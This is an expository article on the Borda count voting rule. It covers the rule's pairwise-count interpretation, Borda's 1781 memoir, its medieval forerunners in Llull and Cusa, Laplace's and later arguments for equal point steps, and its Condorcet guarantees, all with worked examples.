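# The Borda count: how it scores rankings, the axioms behind it, and how robust it is

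## How does the Borda count turn rankings into a result?

The Borda count is a voting rule for elections with three or more candidates. Each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst, and candidates earn points that fall in equal steps from first place to last. With four candidates, for example, a candidate earns 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and none for each last. The candidate with the highest total wins. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French mathematician and naval engineer, although Nicholas of Cusa had proposed a version of it in the fifteenth century. Slovenia fills two seats in its National Assembly this way, and many private organisations and competitions use the rule or something close to it.

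The Borda count is part of social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Majority rule is the obvious choice when there are only two candidates and all voters and both candidates are treated equally. With three or more candidates, "the one the majority wants" can mean several different things.

### Ballots and some ways to count them

A ballot here is a complete ranking without ties. "A-B-C" means A first, B second and C last. A *profile* is all the voters' rankings in one election. A *voting rule* turns any profile into a result, which may be a single winner, several tied winners or a ranking of all the candidates. The rules below treat all voters alike, so we only need to know how many people cast each ranking. For now, we assume that everyone ranks sincerely.

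How much hangs on the choice of rule is easy to see from a small profile that the mathematician Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, uses. Fifteen people have to agree on one drink:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Milk | Wine | Beer |
| 5 | Beer | Wine | Milk |
| 4 | Wine | Beer | Milk |

Under *plurality*, the most common rule in practice, the candidate with the most first places wins, which here is Milk with 6.

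*Instant-runoff voting*, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places if no candidate has more than half of them. Each of that candidate's ballots then goes to the highest-ranked remaining candidate on it, and the process repeats until someone has a majority. Here Wine is eliminated first, with 4 first places. All four of its ballots rank Beer next, so Beer beats Milk by 9 to 6.

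We can also compare the candidates two at a time. The *pairwise count* of one candidate over another is the number of voters who rank the first above the second. Wine's pairwise count is 9 over Milk (against 6 the other way) and 10 over Beer (against 5). A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival in one-on-one comparisons, and a *Condorcet loser* is one who loses to every rival in those comparisons. The terms are named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), Borda's contemporary and opponent in this debate. Here Wine is the Condorcet winner, and Milk, the plurality winner, is the Condorcet loser.

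There can be at most one Condorcet winner, and there may be none. Suppose three voters cast the ballots A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, called a *majority cycle*. If such a group votes on two candidates at a time and eliminates the loser, whoever sets the order of votes can choose the winner, because the candidate who enters last always wins. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.

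### Points for places

Plurality and the Borda count belong to one family. A *scoring rule* for m candidates starts from a list of numbers, or vector, (s₁, s₂, ..., sₘ), in which no number is larger than the one before it and the first is larger than the last. Every ballot gives s₁ points to the candidate in first place, s₂ to the candidate in second place, and so on down, and the rule orders the candidates by their totals. Plurality is the vector (1, 0, ..., 0). Formula One motor racing gives 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points to its first ten finishers, which in effect makes each race a voter. The Borda count is the vector

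(m−1, m−2, ..., 1, 0),

and a candidate's total on this scale is the *Borda score*.

With three candidates, a single number is enough to describe the whole family. The economists Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, fix the first place at 1 point and the last at 0, which leaves only the value s of a second place, somewhere between 0 and 1. Plurality is s = 0 and the Borda count is s = ½. On this scale the drinks score as follows:

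- Milk: 6
- Beer: 5 + 4s
- Wine: 4 + 11s

At s = 0, which is plurality, the order is Milk, Beer, Wine. Wine overtakes Beer when s passes 1/7 and Milk when s passes 2/11, and Beer overtakes Milk when s passes ¼. Saari notes that the same fifteen ballots give seven different rankings, counting the ties at the three crossing points. The Borda count uses s = ½, which is past all three, so it ranks the drinks Wine, Beer, Milk, the reverse of plurality's order. On the 2, 1, 0 scale, their totals are 19, 14 and 12.

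A slightly larger election is worth counting in full. Three voters rank four candidates. Two of them cast A-B-C-D and the third casts B-C-D-A.

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B wins, and A, the first choice of two voters out of three, loses.

Writers on the subject do not all use the same scale. Borda himself gave 1 point for a last place and m for a first, where modern authors mostly start from 0. The difference is harmless. Suppose someone multiplies every number in the vector by a positive constant a and then adds a constant b. With n voters, a candidate whose old total was S now has

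aS + nb.

The term nb is the same for everybody, because every candidate appears once on every ballot, and multiplying by a positive number cannot change who is ahead of whom. So the ranking stays as it was. The three-voter election comes out like this on four such scales:

| Points for places 1 to 4 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (Borda's own) | 9 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
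| 1, ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 2 | 2⅓ | 1⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 3 | 5 | −1 | −7 |

All four are the Borda count because they have equal steps between places, and only the relative size of the steps affects the result. Squaring the usual points gives 9, 4, 1, 0, which is a different scoring rule. Higher places still earn more points, but the steps are unequal, and A now beats B by 18 to 17. The argument about the constant b also requires complete ballots. If voters may leave candidates off, the term nb is no longer the same for every candidate, and election officials have to decide how to score a short ballot.

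### Counting by pairs

There is a second way to reach the same totals, and much of the theory of the Borda count rests on it. Consider one A-B-C-D ballot and imagine that its voter takes part in a separate vote on each of the six possible pairs. The voter supports A in three of these votes (against B, C and D), B in two (against C and D), C in one and D in none. Those are the Borda points: 3, 2, 1, 0. In general, the candidate in place k has m−k rivals below, and place k earns m−k points. *A candidate's points on a ballot equal the number of rivals whom the voter ranks lower.*

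It follows that the Borda score is a sum of pairwise counts. Write N(x, y) for the number of voters who rank x above y. Then

Borda score of x = N(x, y₁) + N(x, y₂) + ... + N(x, yₘ₋₁),

where y₁ to yₘ₋₁ are x's rivals. Both methods count the same thing, namely every instance of a voter ranking x above somebody. The first adds up these instances ballot by ballot and the second rival by rival. Borda already knew of the equivalence and stated it in his own paper.

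Here is the three-voter election again, with each row giving one candidate's pairwise counts over the others:

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 1 | – | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

The table also makes B's victory easier to understand. A wins all three of its contests, but each by 2 to 1. B loses to A by 2 to 1 and takes the other two unanimously. Condorcet's approach records only who won each contest, while the Borda count adds up the votes, so a big win can make up for a narrow defeat. (The scale 3, 1, −1, −3 brings this out most directly, since a candidate's total there is the sum of the winning margins minus the losing ones. For B that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.)

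A larger example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 21 voters and four candidates. Either method gives A 24 points, B 44, C 38 and D 20. B's 44 points come from the 13 voters who rank it above A, the 10 who rank it above C and the 21 who rank it above D. C's 38 come from the 13 who rank it above A, the 11 who rank it above B and the 14 who rank it above D. B wins, even though C beats it 11 to 10 head to head.

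The Borda count can be calculated from the table of pairwise counts alone, so two profiles with the same table must have the same Borda result. Their plurality results can differ. Suppose two voters cast A-B-C and C-B-A in one election, and two voters cast B-A-C and C-A-B in another. In both elections, every pairwise count is 1 and all three candidates have a Borda score of 2. But the plurality winners are A and C in the first election and B and C in the second.

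The other consequence is that a Condorcet loser can never win. Each of the n voters casts one vote in every pairwise contest, so the average Borda score is always n(m−1)/2. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m−1 contests, so its score is below that average and some other candidate's is above it. Milk, for instance, scored 12 when the average was 15. Doi and Nakamura cite a theorem, stated by Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein in 1976, that no other scoring rule has this guarantee. If the steps between ranks are even slightly unequal, a Condorcet loser wins in some profile.

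### Why people disagree about its robustness

People mean different things when they call the Borda count robust. Saari argues that it allows fewer paradoxical results than any other scoring rule, and that voters are less likely to manipulate it successfully. In the experiments of *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020), Borda winners usually withstood more random swaps of candidates on the ballots than plurality winners did. Nunley (2026), in *Democracy on Rugged Landscapes*, simulated a population that repeatedly votes on its own laws. The Borda count gave the best average outcome over a wide middle range of complexity, but other rules did better at both extremes. Critics object that a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, and that a party can change the result by putting up extra candidates. Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, call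 majority rule the most robust because it satisfies five standard conditions over a larger class of possible sets of voter preferences than essentially any other rule.

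## What did Borda argue in his 1781 memoir?

Borda makes his case for the rule in the nine pages of *On elections by ballot*. He argues that plurality voting can elect the wrong candidate, proposes a remedy, and finally works out how large a plurality must be to rule out this error.

Borda's memoir is usually dated 1781, the year on the Paris Academy of Sciences volume that contains it. The Academy's volumes ran about three years late, and this one came out in 1784. Borda says in a footnote that he had presented the ideas to the Academy on 16 June 1770, but historians have found no trace of that presentation in the archives. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784*, reconstructs the later events from the Academy's minutes. On 14 July 1784 Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, announced a book on the mathematics of majority decisions and asked for two referees, who reported three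 days later. On 21 July Borda read his memoir to the Academy, apparently to claim priority. Condorcet, who also edited the Academy's publications, added the memoir at the last minute to the volume then in press. Condorcet's book came out in 1785.

The 1770 date rests mostly on Borda's word. Condorcet repeated it in print, but he may have taken it from Borda. Brian finds it realistic that Borda raised the subject around then, because the academicians had been arguing about reforms to their institution. According to Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, the members voted on a ranked list of candidates for each vacancy and sent it to the king, who usually followed it.

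### The fault in plurality voting

Borda begins with an opinion that, as far as he knows, nobody had ever disputed: the candidate with the most votes is the one the voters prefer. He accepts this for two candidates and denies it for any larger number. His example has 21 voters and three candidates. He gives the complete ballots only later in the memoir, but it is easier to have them from the start:

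| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C. But 13 of the 21 voters rank A last, so A loses head-to-head to both B and C by 13 to 8. A is therefore the Condorcet loser, as Milk was in the drinks election, and Borda concludes that the voters really want to exclude A.

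A wins only because B and C divide the other 13 votes almost equally. Borda compares them to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

Borda attributes the problem to ballots that record only a voter's first choice. A voter who names only B has placed B above everyone else, but has not said whether C is a close second or the worst of the field. Borda thinks this missing information matters because a candidate's claim to the post depends on where all the voters place him, including those who prefer somebody else. He concludes that a good method must let each voter compare every candidate with every other. He considers two such methods, ranking all the candidates and voting separately on each pair.

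### Election by order of merit

Borda called the first method, which is the Borda count, "election by order of merit." The difficulty is deciding how many points each place is worth.

Borda starts from a single ballot that ranks A first, B second and C third. In this voter's opinion, B's merit lies somewhere between A's and C's, but B may be almost as good as A or barely better than C. Since the ballot gives no reason to put B closer to one than to the other, Borda says we must count A's superiority over B as equal to B's superiority over C.

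Borda says only that the same reasoning applies to four candidates, without giving the details. On the ballot A-B-C-D, B lies somewhere between A and C, so by that reasoning the steps from A to B and from B to C are equal. Likewise, C lies somewhere between B and D, so the steps from B to C and from C to D are equal.

That settles the steps within one ballot, but the count also has to add up points from different ballots. Here Borda appeals to the equality of the voters. Because all of them are equal, he argues, a given place must stand for the same degree of merit whoever assigns it and whichever candidate receives it. If a last place is worth a and each step up is worth b, the places on every ballot are worth

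a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, ...

from the bottom upwards. Borda sees that the choice of a and b makes no difference to the comparison and sets both to 1. His 21 ballots then give these totals:

| | First places × 3 | Second places × 2 | Third places × 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 3 = 24 | 0 | 13 × 1 = 13 | 37 |
| B | 7 × 3 = 21 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 42 |
| C | 6 × 3 = 18 | 14 × 2 = 28 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 47 |

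The order is C, B, A, the reverse of the plurality order. C has the fewest first places, but only one voter ranks C last.

Borda's argument for equal steps rests on what a ballot counter can justifiably infer from a ranking. It does not require voters to see the candidates as evenly spaced. One voter may think A and B are excellent and C is a disaster, while another thinks A is excellent and B and C are about equally poor. Both submit the ballot A-B-C, so the counter cannot see the difference between their views.

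It is less clear that this ignorance justifies equal points, because having no reason to think the steps differ is weaker than having a reason to think they are the same. Borda also appeals to the equality of voters. That is a good reason to give each voter the same say, but Borda also concludes from it that a first place stands for the same amount of merit on every ballot. A voter who sees almost no difference among the candidates therefore moves the totals as much as one who sees an enormous difference. Later writers have looked for other grounds for the equal steps.

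### The same result from pairwise votes

The other way to collect full opinions is what Borda calls "particular elections", one for each pair of candidates. With his 21 ballots, each of the three contests happens to end 13 to 8. B beats A, C beats A, and C beats B. Borda gives every candidate the sum of the votes received in all contests:

- A: 8 + 8 = 16
- B: 13 + 8 = 21
- C: 13 + 13 = 26

On the 2, 1, 0 scale, the Borda scores are 16, 21 and 26. The totals of 37, 42 and 47 are each larger by 21, the number of voters, so the gaps between the candidates are the same.

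Borda proves that this is not a coincidence. His proof uses the link between places and pairwise votes described earlier. With three candidates, a first place is worth two pairwise votes, a second place one, and a third place none.

The proof assumes that the pairwise results come from a set of rankings. Borda says that we may always suppose this, which is not strictly true. Rankings always determine pairwise results, but when people vote on each pair separately, the results may not match any set of rankings. If all 21 voters chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, for example, no set of rankings would fit. Borda's sums would still be defined, but they would no longer correspond to an order of merit.

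Borda recommends rankings in practice because the number of pairwise votes grows quickly. Three candidates need three votes and ten need 45. He does not explain why he describes the pairwise method. Barnett suggests Borda may have wanted to reassure sceptics, since nobody objects to an election between two candidates.

Borda's criticism of plurality looks at who wins each pairwise contest, but his own rule adds up the votes in those contests. In his example both approaches favour C, who is the Condorcet winner, although Barnett notes that Borda never remarks on it. They disagree in the three-voter election counted earlier, where A wins every contest but B has the highest Borda score. Borda does not discuss such cases, and Condorcet later used them against the rule.

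McLean and London (1992), in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting*, think that Borda was appealing to the principle that a Condorcet winner should win, without defining it. His words commit him only to the weaker principle that a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest should not win. The Borda count always satisfies this weaker principle, but in the memoir Borda shows only that his rule gets the right answer in his example.

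Some accounts of the example give different totals because the Academy's volume also contains a summary of the memoir, which Condorcet wrote as secretary, and the summary changes one ballot. The single A-B-C ballot becomes an eighth A-C-B ballot, so all eight of A's supporters rank C second. C now beats B by 14 to 7, and the totals are 16 for A, 20 for B and 27 for C. The order of the candidates is the same.

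### How large a plurality is large enough?

Borda ends by asking when we can be certain that the leader in a plurality vote would also have won by order of merit, if we know only how many first places each candidate received.

He answers by constructing the worst case for the leader. Call the leader A and the runner-up B, with y and z first places. There are m candidates and n voters. The worst that can happen to A is that everyone who does not rank A first ranks A last, while everyone who does not rank B first ranks B second. On the scale from m−1 down to 0, which gives the same result as Borda's own and makes the algebra shorter, the scores are

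A: (m−1)y

B: (m−1)z + (m−2)(n−z) = z + (m−2)n.

A is therefore certain to finish ahead of B if

(m−1)y > z + (m−2)n.

The requirement becomes harder to meet as z grows. It is hardest when B has all the first places that A lacks, so that z = n−y. Substituting this gives my > (m−1)n, or

**y > n(m−1)/m.**

To be certain of also winning under Borda's count, a plurality leader needs more than half the votes with two candidates, more than two thirds with three, and more than three quarters with four. The winner of a two-way contest always has more than half, so Borda takes this as confirmation that plurality works only when there are two candidates.

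In an election with 21 voters and three candidates, 14 first places do not guarantee that A wins. If those 14 voters all rank B second and the other seven vote B-C-A, A and B tie at 28 points. With 15 first places, A is certain to win. These figures assume that we know nothing about how the remaining votes fell. If we know that the remaining first places split evenly between B and C, 13 are enough for A. A then gets 26 points, while B and C, with 4 first places each, can get at most 25.

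Borda treats the threshold as a measure of how little a plurality proves, but it also shows that his own rule can reject a candidate whom most voters rank first. Suppose 13 of the 21 voters cast A-B-C and the other 8 cast B-C-A. More than half of the voters rank A first, yet B wins the Borda count by 29 points to 26. Whether that counts against plurality or against the Borda count depends on what one thinks an election should find out.

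The required share rises towards the whole electorate as the number of candidates grows. Once there are at least as many candidates as voters, n(m−1)/m is no smaller than n−1, so only a unanimous vote is enough. Borda calls this an extraordinary result and says that it would justify the custom of "a nation of the North" in electing its king. In his summary, Condorcet identifies the country as Poland, where the law required unanimity and any Polish nobleman could be elected, so there were at least as many possible candidates as voters. Condorcet found the coincidence curious but doubted that the people who wrote the law had reasoned this way.

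Borda closes the memoir by observing that everything in it applies equally to a society choosing among several proposals, since such a decision is an election among opinions.

### Two medieval forerunners

Historians have found two much earlier writers on the same problem, the Mallorcan theologian and missionary Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1316) and Nicholas of Cusa (1401–1464), a German church lawyer who later served as a papal legate. Of the two, only Cusa proposed the method now called the Borda count.

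Llull described three procedures for church elections, all based on votes between two candidates at a time. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, published the earliest text, which Llull wrote before 1283, and translated all three. In the earliest procedure, two candidates leave the room and the others vote on which of them is worthier. The winner receives one dot, or both do if the vote is tied. The electors repeat this for every pair, which takes 120 votes for 16 candidates. The person with the most dots wins. A narrow victory earns the same one dot as a unanimous one. Modern writers call this Copeland's rule, and it can elect a different winner from the Borda count. In the three-voter election it would elect A, with three dots to B's two. In his last text, dated 1 July 1299, Llull shortened the procedure. The loser of each vote drops out and the winner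 meets the next candidate, so an election with nine candidates takes 8 votes instead of 36. However, candidates who enter late have an advantage.

The text in between, a chapter of Llull's novel *Blanquerna* from about 1283, is the doubtful case. In it, a nun called Natana explains to her convent how to choose an abbess from nine candidates. The winner should be the one with "the most votes in the most" of the 36 cells of a table, which has one cell for each pair of candidates. McLean and London took this to mean that the electors add up each candidate's votes over all her contests, which would be Borda's pairwise method five centuries before Borda. In a footnote, they mentioned the other reading, that the electors count contests won, but rejected it because they had no other evidence that Llull had the idea. The text with the dots supplied that evidence. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social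 Choice in Medieval Europe* (2008), accept that it seems to settle the question in favour of counting wins.

The new evidence also has a weak point, because the text survives in a single fifteenth-century manuscript that does not name its author. Hägele and Pukelsheim attribute it to Llull because the oldest list of his works includes an item that fits, and because it follows another of his works in the manuscript. The text also refers readers to several of his books, so the attribution seems fairly safe. The reading of the novel is an inference from the text.

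Cusa's proposal is not in such doubt. He wrote *The Catholic Concordance* in 1433–34, during the church council at Basel, and included a method for electing the king of the Romans, the future emperor. Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim reprint and translate the chapter on this method in *The Church, the Councils, & Reform*, edited by Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto (2008). In Cusa's example with ten candidates, each elector receives ten slips, each with one candidate's name and the numbers 1 to 10. He marks 1 for the least suitable candidate, 2 for the next and so on up to 10 for the best. To keep the vote secret, all the electors use the same ink and identical pens. They drop the slips into an empty sack, a priest reads them out, and a teller adds up the numbers. The candidate with the highest total wins. This is the Borda count on the scale that Borda used.

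Cusa was confident that nobody could find a better method, but he added a precaution. An elector who is also a candidate does not receive the slip with his own name, so he cannot give himself a 10. Hägele and Pukelsheim point out that this rule can defeat a candidate whom every elector considers best. Suppose all seven electors agree that one of them is the best candidate. He receives 10 points from each of the other six, or 60 in total. If they also agree on the second-best candidate, and he is not an elector, he receives 9 points from each of the seven and wins with 63.

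Cusa knew at least some of Llull's work. The only known copy of the 1299 text comes from Cusa's library and is probably in his handwriting. Hägele and Pukelsheim doubt that he studied it closely, partly because mistakes in the copy suggest that the writer was not following the argument. McLean and colleagues think that he understood Llull's method and deliberately rejected it. They rely on Cusa's statement that his own method includes every comparison an elector can make. Neither argument is conclusive, but on both accounts the idea of giving points for ranks was Cusa's own.

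McLean and colleagues would rename the rule after Cusa. There is no evidence that Borda had read Cusa's work. Borda proved what Cusa had only asserted, that the totals take account of all the comparisons between candidates. He also gave a reason for the equal steps in points between consecutive ranks, which Cusa's chapter lacks.

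## Why are the steps between ranks equal?

The Borda count is one of infinitely many scoring rules, and organisations often choose unequal steps. Tabarrok and Spector note in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?* (1999) that American baseball writers give their top player 14 points, the next one 9, the next 8 and so on down to 1. Nauru gives its parliamentary candidates 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Borda argued for equal steps because a ballot gives no reason to make one step larger than another, but this doesn't explain why ignorance should lead to equal points. Later writers have better arguments. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the points as averages of the merits that voters might have had in mind. Another argument starts from the pairwise counts and assumes nothing about merit.

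### How much the points matter

Take Borda's 21 ballots again and give 1 point for a first place, s for a second and 0 for a third. The totals are:

- A: 8
- B: 7 + 7s
- C: 6 + 14s

At s = 1/7, all three candidates tie with 8 points. Below that value the order is A, B, C, and above it the order is C, B, A. Raising the value of a second place from 0.14 to 0.15 therefore reverses the result, even though no ballot has changed. The Borda count (s = ½) and Nauru's rule (s = ¼ with three candidates) are both well above 1/7, so both give the order C, B, A.

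The economists Tabarrok and Spector did the same exercise for the American presidential election of 1860. Abraham Lincoln won with 39.8% of the popular vote, ahead of Stephen Douglas with 29.4%, John Breckinridge with 18.2% and John Bell with 12.6%. Nobody recorded the voters' lower preferences, so any re-scoring depends on a reconstruction. Tabarrok and Spector used one from the political scientist William Riker and made another by writing to 100 historians and averaging the 13 usable replies.

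Both reconstructions assume that every Lincoln voter ranked Breckinridge, the pro-slavery candidate, last. They differ mainly in whom Lincoln's voters ranked second. Riker gives about three quarters of those second places to Bell, while the historians give slightly more than half to Douglas. The table shows the two leading candidates and their totals per 100 voters under several sets of points, calculated from the two published profiles.

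| Points for places 1 to 4 | Riker's estimate | Historians' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (plurality) | Lincoln 40, Douglas 29 | Lincoln 40, Douglas 29 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | Bell 58, Lincoln 54 | Douglas 66, Bell 59 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (Borda) | Douglas 180, Lincoln 164 | Douglas 195, Bell 171 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | Douglas 99, Bell 92 | Douglas 100, Bell 99 |

Tabarrok and Spector conclude that Douglas was plausibly the candidate who best represented the voters. The historians' figures support this strongly. If third and fourth places earn nothing, Douglas overtakes Lincoln once a second place is worth about 0.4 of a first. Riker's figures support it less well, because Douglas stays behind Lincoln unless third places also earn points, and Bell wins if a second place is worth more than about 0.86 of a first.

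The exercise also ignores the electoral college and assumes that every voter could choose among all four candidates, although the parties printed their own ballots and no candidate had electors in every state. Tabarrok and Spector acknowledge that under different rules the parties would have campaigned differently and might have nominated other people. Their results are about how to interpret the 1860 vote, and we can't infer from them who would have become president.

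Sometimes the points make no difference. Ratliff (2014), in *1992 U.S. Presidential Election*, gives the figures from an October 1992 poll in which 2,489 people named both a first and a second choice. With points 1, s, 0 the totals are:

- Clinton: 1260 + 669s
- Bush: 958 + 645s
- Perot: 271 + 1175s

Perot gains the most from second places, but the order is Clinton, Bush, Perot for every s from 0 to 1.

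Ranked ballots from American elections give some idea of how often the choice matters. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (McCune and McCune, 2025) compared several voting methods on such ballots. Plurality and a version of the Borda count chose the same winner about 76% of the time, the lowest agreement between any two methods compared.

### Laplace's argument from average merit

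In *The Analytic Theory of Probabilities*, Laplace supposes that each voter mentally gives every candidate a merit between 0 and a maximum a, but the ballot records only the order. He treats all combinations of merits that fit that order as equally likely, then works out the average merit of the candidate in each place.

With two candidates, the possible merits are all the pairs (t₁, t₂) in which a ≥ t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ 0. To average t₁ over them, we integrate t₁ over that region, which gives a³/3, and divide by the region's area, a²/2. The answer is ⅔a. The same calculation for t₂ gives ⅓a. With m candidates, the average for the candidate in place r is

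a(m − r + 1)/(m + 1).

With three candidates, the values are ¾a, ½a and ¼a. The steps are equal, and multiplying each value by (m+1)/a gives m, m−1, ..., 1, the points on Borda's own scale.

We can see why the spacing is even without doing the integrals. If we place m+1 points at random on a circle of circumference 1, the arcs between neighbouring points all have the same average length, 1/(m+1), by symmetry. If we then cut the circle at one of the points and straighten it into a line from 0 to 1, the other m points are independent draws from a uniform distribution, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The arcs become the gaps between neighbouring draws and the gaps at each end, so the expected values of the sorted draws are 1/(m+1) apart.

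This improves on Borda's argument because the assumption is now explicit and the equal steps follow from it. The averages are still evenly spaced when voters use different scales, with some seeing large differences among the candidates and others small ones, as long as the ballots give no clue to which voters are which.

Adding up these averages for each candidate gives the best estimate of the total merit that the electorate sees in that candidate. Modern authors use "utility" for how good a voter would find a candidate's election, and "welfare" for, in the simplest case, the sum of all the voters' utilities. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) credits Weber (1978) with the theorem that the Borda count maximises expected welfare when utilities are uniformly distributed.

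Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, set out the general result, which they credit to Boutilier and colleagues. If voters draw their utilities independently from the same distribution, and that distribution is symmetric across candidates, then the best number of points for each place is the expected utility of the candidate in that place. No other rule that uses only the rankings, scoring rule or not, gives higher expected welfare.

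### When other points are better

The same theorem shows how much depends on the uniform distribution, since other distributions lead to other points. Laplace had already found one such case. Suppose a tribunal has to decide which of m possible causes produced some event, and each judge ranks the causes from most to least probable. Exactly one cause is the true one, so a judge's probabilities must add up to 1. The average probability of the cause in place r is now

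(1/m)(1/m + 1/(m−1) + ... + 1/r).

For three causes this gives 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. The step from first to second is twice the step from second to third, so on the 1, s, 0 scale a second place is worth only ⅓. Laplace says a tribunal should use these points, but an electoral assembly should use equal steps because an elector may think highly of several candidates at once. At least where only one opinion can be true, this contradicts Borda's remark that his method applies unchanged to an election among opinions.

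Here are the best points for four candidates under several assumptions, rescaled so that a first place earns 3 and a last place 0:

| How a voter's utilities arise | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shares of a fixed total (Laplace's tribunal) | 3 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) | 3 | 1.93 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Each candidate either good or bad, with even chances | 3 | 2.14 | 0.86 | 0 |

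In the last row, a voter orders the good candidates randomly among themselves and does the same with the bad ones. The resulting points are those of the rule Armstrong and Mattei list as binomial voting.

Equal steps are hardest to justify when the distribution is lopsided. If voters typically see one outstanding candidate and a crowd of mediocre ones, the first step should be the largest. Symmetric distributions give points close to those of the Borda count, and with three candidates they all give exactly s = ½, because the middle one of three draws is on average at the centre. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* shows that points that are best for one distribution can do extremely badly under another that is almost the same. Near the uniform distribution, however, the Borda count's expected welfare remains close to the best possible.

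The best points also depend on the aim. Armstrong and Mattei also consider maximizing the product of the voters' utilities, which falls sharply if even a few voters find a candidate nearly worthless. For large electorates, the best points for each rank are then the expected logarithms of the utilities at that rank. With three candidates and uniform draws, second place is worth ⅔ on a scale from 0 for last to 1 for first, so the step from last to second is the larger one. Laplace's equal steps therefore require both drawing the utilities uniformly and adding them up. He also thought the rule would be the best one if electors did not so often put their favourite's most dangerous rivals last.

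### Equal steps and pairwise counts

One can defend the Borda count without any of these assumptions about utility. The Borda score is a sum of pairwise counts, and the Borda count, on any scale, is the only scoring rule whose totals depend only on those counts. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, credits this result to John Smith (1973) and to Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976).

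The proof needs only two ballots. On one of them, x is in place k and y is immediately below, in place k+1. On the other, y is in place j and x is immediately below, in place j+1. Now swap x and y on both ballots. One voter still prefers x to y and the other still prefers y to x. Since the two candidates are neighbours on both ballots, neither has moved past anyone else. All the pairwise counts are therefore unchanged. But x's total was sₖ + sⱼ₊₁ before the swap and is sₖ₊₁ + sⱼ after it. If totals depend only on pairwise counts, these must be equal, and so

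sₖ − sₖ₊₁ = sⱼ − sⱼ₊₁.

The places k and j were arbitrary, so every step is the same size.

When a voter ranks x immediately above y, the ballot adds one step to x's lead over y. If the steps are unequal, that preference counts for more at some places on the ballot than at others. Plurality is the extreme case, because its only step is between first and second place. According to the historians' profile of the 1860 election, about 58% of voters preferred Douglas to Lincoln. Half of them had Douglas as their first choice. The other half voted for Bell or Breckinridge, so their preference for Douglas over Lincoln had no effect on the result under plurality.

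### What equal steps guarantee

As we saw earlier, a Condorcet loser always scores below the average of n(m−1)/2 and so can never win. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in each of its m−1 pairwise contests, so it scores above the average. Some other candidate must then score below the average, so *a Condorcet winner can never finish last*. It also always finishes ahead of any Condorcet loser. *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting*, a post by Tabarrok on Marginal Revolution, cites Saari for the point that no other scoring rule guarantees this order.

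These guarantees are fairly weak. Merlin notes that a Condorcet winner can finish next to last and a Condorcet loser can finish second. Suppose four voters cast A-B-C-D and three cast C-B-D-A. A beats every rival 4 to 3, but the Borda scores are B 14, C 13, A 12 and D 3. If we reverse all seven ballots, A becomes a Condorcet loser and finishes second.

Other scoring rules lack even these protections. Fishburn and Gehrlein's theorem, mentioned earlier, shows this for Condorcet losers. Doi and Nakamura credit the result for Condorcet winners to Smith, who stated in 1973 that the Borda count is the only scoring rule under which a Condorcet winner never finishes last.

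With three candidates it is easy to see why. Suppose a second place is worth less than ½, say 0.4. Begin with 24 voters, six for each of the ballots A-B-C, A-C-B, B-C-A and C-B-A. Every pairwise contest is a 12–12 tie, yet A has 12 points while B and C have 10.8 each. Now one more voter arrives and casts B-C-A. A loses to both rivals by 13 to 12 and is the Condorcet loser, but A still wins:

- A: 12
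- B: 7 + 12 × 0.4 = 11.8
- C: 6 + 13 × 0.4 = 11.2

Under plurality, the same 25 ballots elect A by a wider margin, with 12 points to 7 and 6. If s is closer to ½, A's lead in the tied election is smaller, but we can make it as large as we like by adding voters in the same proportions. One extra ballot then breaks every pairwise tie without closing the gap in points. When s is above ½, second places are worth too much, so the construction starts instead from equal numbers of B-A-C and C-A-B ballots. Reversing the ballots gives Smith's half of the result. For example, if we reverse the 25 ballots and set s = 0.6, A beats each rival head to head by 13 to 12 but finishes last.

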